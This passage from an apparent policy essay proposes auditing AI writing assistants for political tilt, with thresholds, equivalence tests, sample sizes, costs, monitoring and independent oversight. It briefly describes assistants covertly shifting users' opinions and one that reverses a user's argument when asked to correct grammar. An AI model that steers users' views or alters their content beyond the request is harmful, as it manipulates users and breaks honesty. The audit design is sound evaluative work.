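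The audit needs no volunteers. Researchers would take about 200 issues, as *IssueBench* does, and collect drafts, edits and inline suggestions on each. They would test the finished product, with the company's own instructions in place, in each of its main languages. The requests should read like real ones and not reveal the user's position. For edits, researchers would submit equal numbers of posts from each side. With 1,000 different requests per issue, the standard error of the tilt is at most about 0.03. Researchers also need to check a sample of the classifier's labels against human labels.

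To choose a threshold, they could work backwards from the social media experiment. Its suggestions had a tilt of roughly 0.6 and shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations. If the shift is proportional to the tilt, a shift of 0.05 requires a tilt of:

0.6 × (0.05 / 0.2) = 0.15

Proportionality is a guess, but it gives the audit a starting point. If the tilt is below 0.15 in both directions on every contested issue, the company can skip the experiment and release the assistant. Otherwise, it should run the experiment.

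Ordinary models may well exceed the 0.15 tilt threshold on dozens of issues, too many to test them all. Researchers could test the four contested issues with the most tilt and one with almost none. If opinions shift just as much on the fifth issue, tilt predicts the shifts poorly, and the audit needs a different threshold or a better measure.

Companies should fix some faults without waiting for an experiment, such as an assistant reversing a user's argument when asked to correct the grammar.

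### An experiment with the default assistant

In the second stage, people would use either the default assistant or a balanced version of it to write about one of the five issues. The balanced version could generate several suggestions each time and choose among them so that both sides appear equally often. Researchers would then audit it to confirm that its tilt is close to zero.

If a balanced version is too hard to build, researchers could compare the default with a version that leans the other way. When both leans are equally strong and equally persuasive, the two groups' opinions differ by twice as much as they would in a balanced comparison. Detecting a shift of 0.05 then takes a quarter as many people, or 1,570 per group. However, this design exposes people to a new bias, and the result is misleading if one side's arguments are more persuasive.

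Participants would give their opinions several weeks before writing, shortly after writing, among questions on other subjects, and again about four weeks later. The main result would be the intent-to-treat effect.

The experiment also needs a check that it can detect an effect. If participants rush through the task and ignore the suggestions, even a badly biased assistant will look harmless. So another group of about 200 people per issue could write with a strongly biased assistant, like the ones in the published experiments. If their opinions shift by less than about 0.2 standard deviations, a small shift with the default assistant is little evidence that it is harmless.

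### Showing that a shift is small

A company could get a "no significant effect" result just by recruiting too few people. An *equivalence test* prevents this because the company must show that any shift is smaller than a stated bound.

Researchers choose a bound on the shift in advance, say 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. They then test whether the data rule out a shift of +0.05 or more, and separately whether the data rule out a shift of −0.05 or less. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that the shift is smaller than the bound. In practice, they only have to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

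The eight-week chatbot experiment shows how this works. Velez and colleagues estimated a shift of 0.034 with a standard error of 0.018, so the 90% interval is:

0.034 ± 1.645 × 0.018 = 0.004 to 0.064

This result would pass with a bound of 0.1 but not 0.05. The interval excludes zero, so the small shift is probably real.

If the assistant truly has no effect, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of passing is:

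n per group = 17.1 / bound² = 17.1 / 0.05² ≈ 6,850

A baseline that correlates at 0.7 with the later answers reduces this to about 3,500. The 90% interval then extends 0.028 on either side of the estimate, which leads to three kinds of result:

| Estimated shift | 90% interval | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.018 to 0.038 | Smaller than the bound | Release and monitor |
| 0.04 | 0.012 to 0.068 | Unclear | Recruit more people |
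| 0.09 | 0.062 to 0.118 | Larger than the bound | Reduce the lean and test again |

Unclear results would be common. Even an assistant that had no effect on any of the five issues would have only a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of passing on all of them at the first attempt. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand how many more people to recruit if the result on an issue is unclear, and correct for analysing the data twice.

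The whole experiment would involve about 36,000 people, with 7,000 for each of five issues and another 1,000 who write with the strongly biased assistants. Paying each person $1.50 for writing and $0.50 for each of the two short surveys would cost about $90,000.

The choice of bound matters more than any other decision. With a bound of 0.2, a study without a baseline would need about 430 people per group, but an assistant that shifted opinions by 0.1 could pass if the study were large enough. By the bell-curve calculation above, that assistant would move about 4% of its users across the midpoint of an evenly divided issue.

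The follow-up needs its own equivalence test. If the shift is above the bound right after writing but clearly below it four weeks later, the company could reasonably release the assistant and reduce the lean in the next update. If the shift is still above the bound at four weeks, the company should fix the lean before release, or withdraw the assistant if it is already on the market.

### Monitoring after release

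An assistant can change after it has passed, so the company should repeat the audit whenever it updates the model or the instructions. It should repeat the experiment if the tilt on any contested issue grows by more than 0.15. Giving a small random share of users the balanced version could also reveal an effect that builds up over months.

Velez and colleagues recommend measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. For a writing assistant, software could count how many users write about each audited issue without storing their text. If the assistant shifts the opinions of users who write about an issue by 0.05, and 1% of users do so, the average shift across all users is 0.0005, and a fix can wait for the next update. If 20% of users write about it in the weeks before a referendum, the average is 0.01, and the company should fix the assistant immediately.

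Outsiders can do part of this too. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors can look for changes in its answers to the same prompts. A company that tried to push its users generally left or right would have to change answers on many subjects, which would make the bias easier to find. The same should be true of a writing assistant if auditors can use it at scale.

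### Who should run the test?

Labs often don't write the instructions for the products that use their models. Jakesch and colleagues made GPT-3 strongly opinionated with two short hidden instructions, so any product maker could undo a lab's work, on purpose or by accident. A lab's test therefore can't show that every product built on its model is safe.

The lab should audit the model, publish the tilt for each issue and share the audit software. The product maker should then run the audit on the finished assistant and pay for the experiment, because it controls when suggestions appear and how long they are. A company that makes both the model and the product would do both jobs. A small firm could rely on the lab's experiment if its assistant works similarly and has no more tilt than the one the lab tested.

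Companies should not grade their own assistants, because a company that chooses the test issues, the balanced version used for comparison and the limit on acceptable opinion shift can make almost any assistant pass. An outside body should make those choices, analyse the raw data, and keep some of the audit requests secret so that companies can't train their models on them.

Britain's AI Security Institute has the experience to run these tests because it has helped run persuasion experiments with tens of thousands of people. But it is part of a government, and governments have a stake in how assistants write about their policies. It would be safer for an independent panel with members from across the political spectrum to choose the issues and define balance. Governments could then only require developers of the most widely used assistants to have them tested and publish the results.
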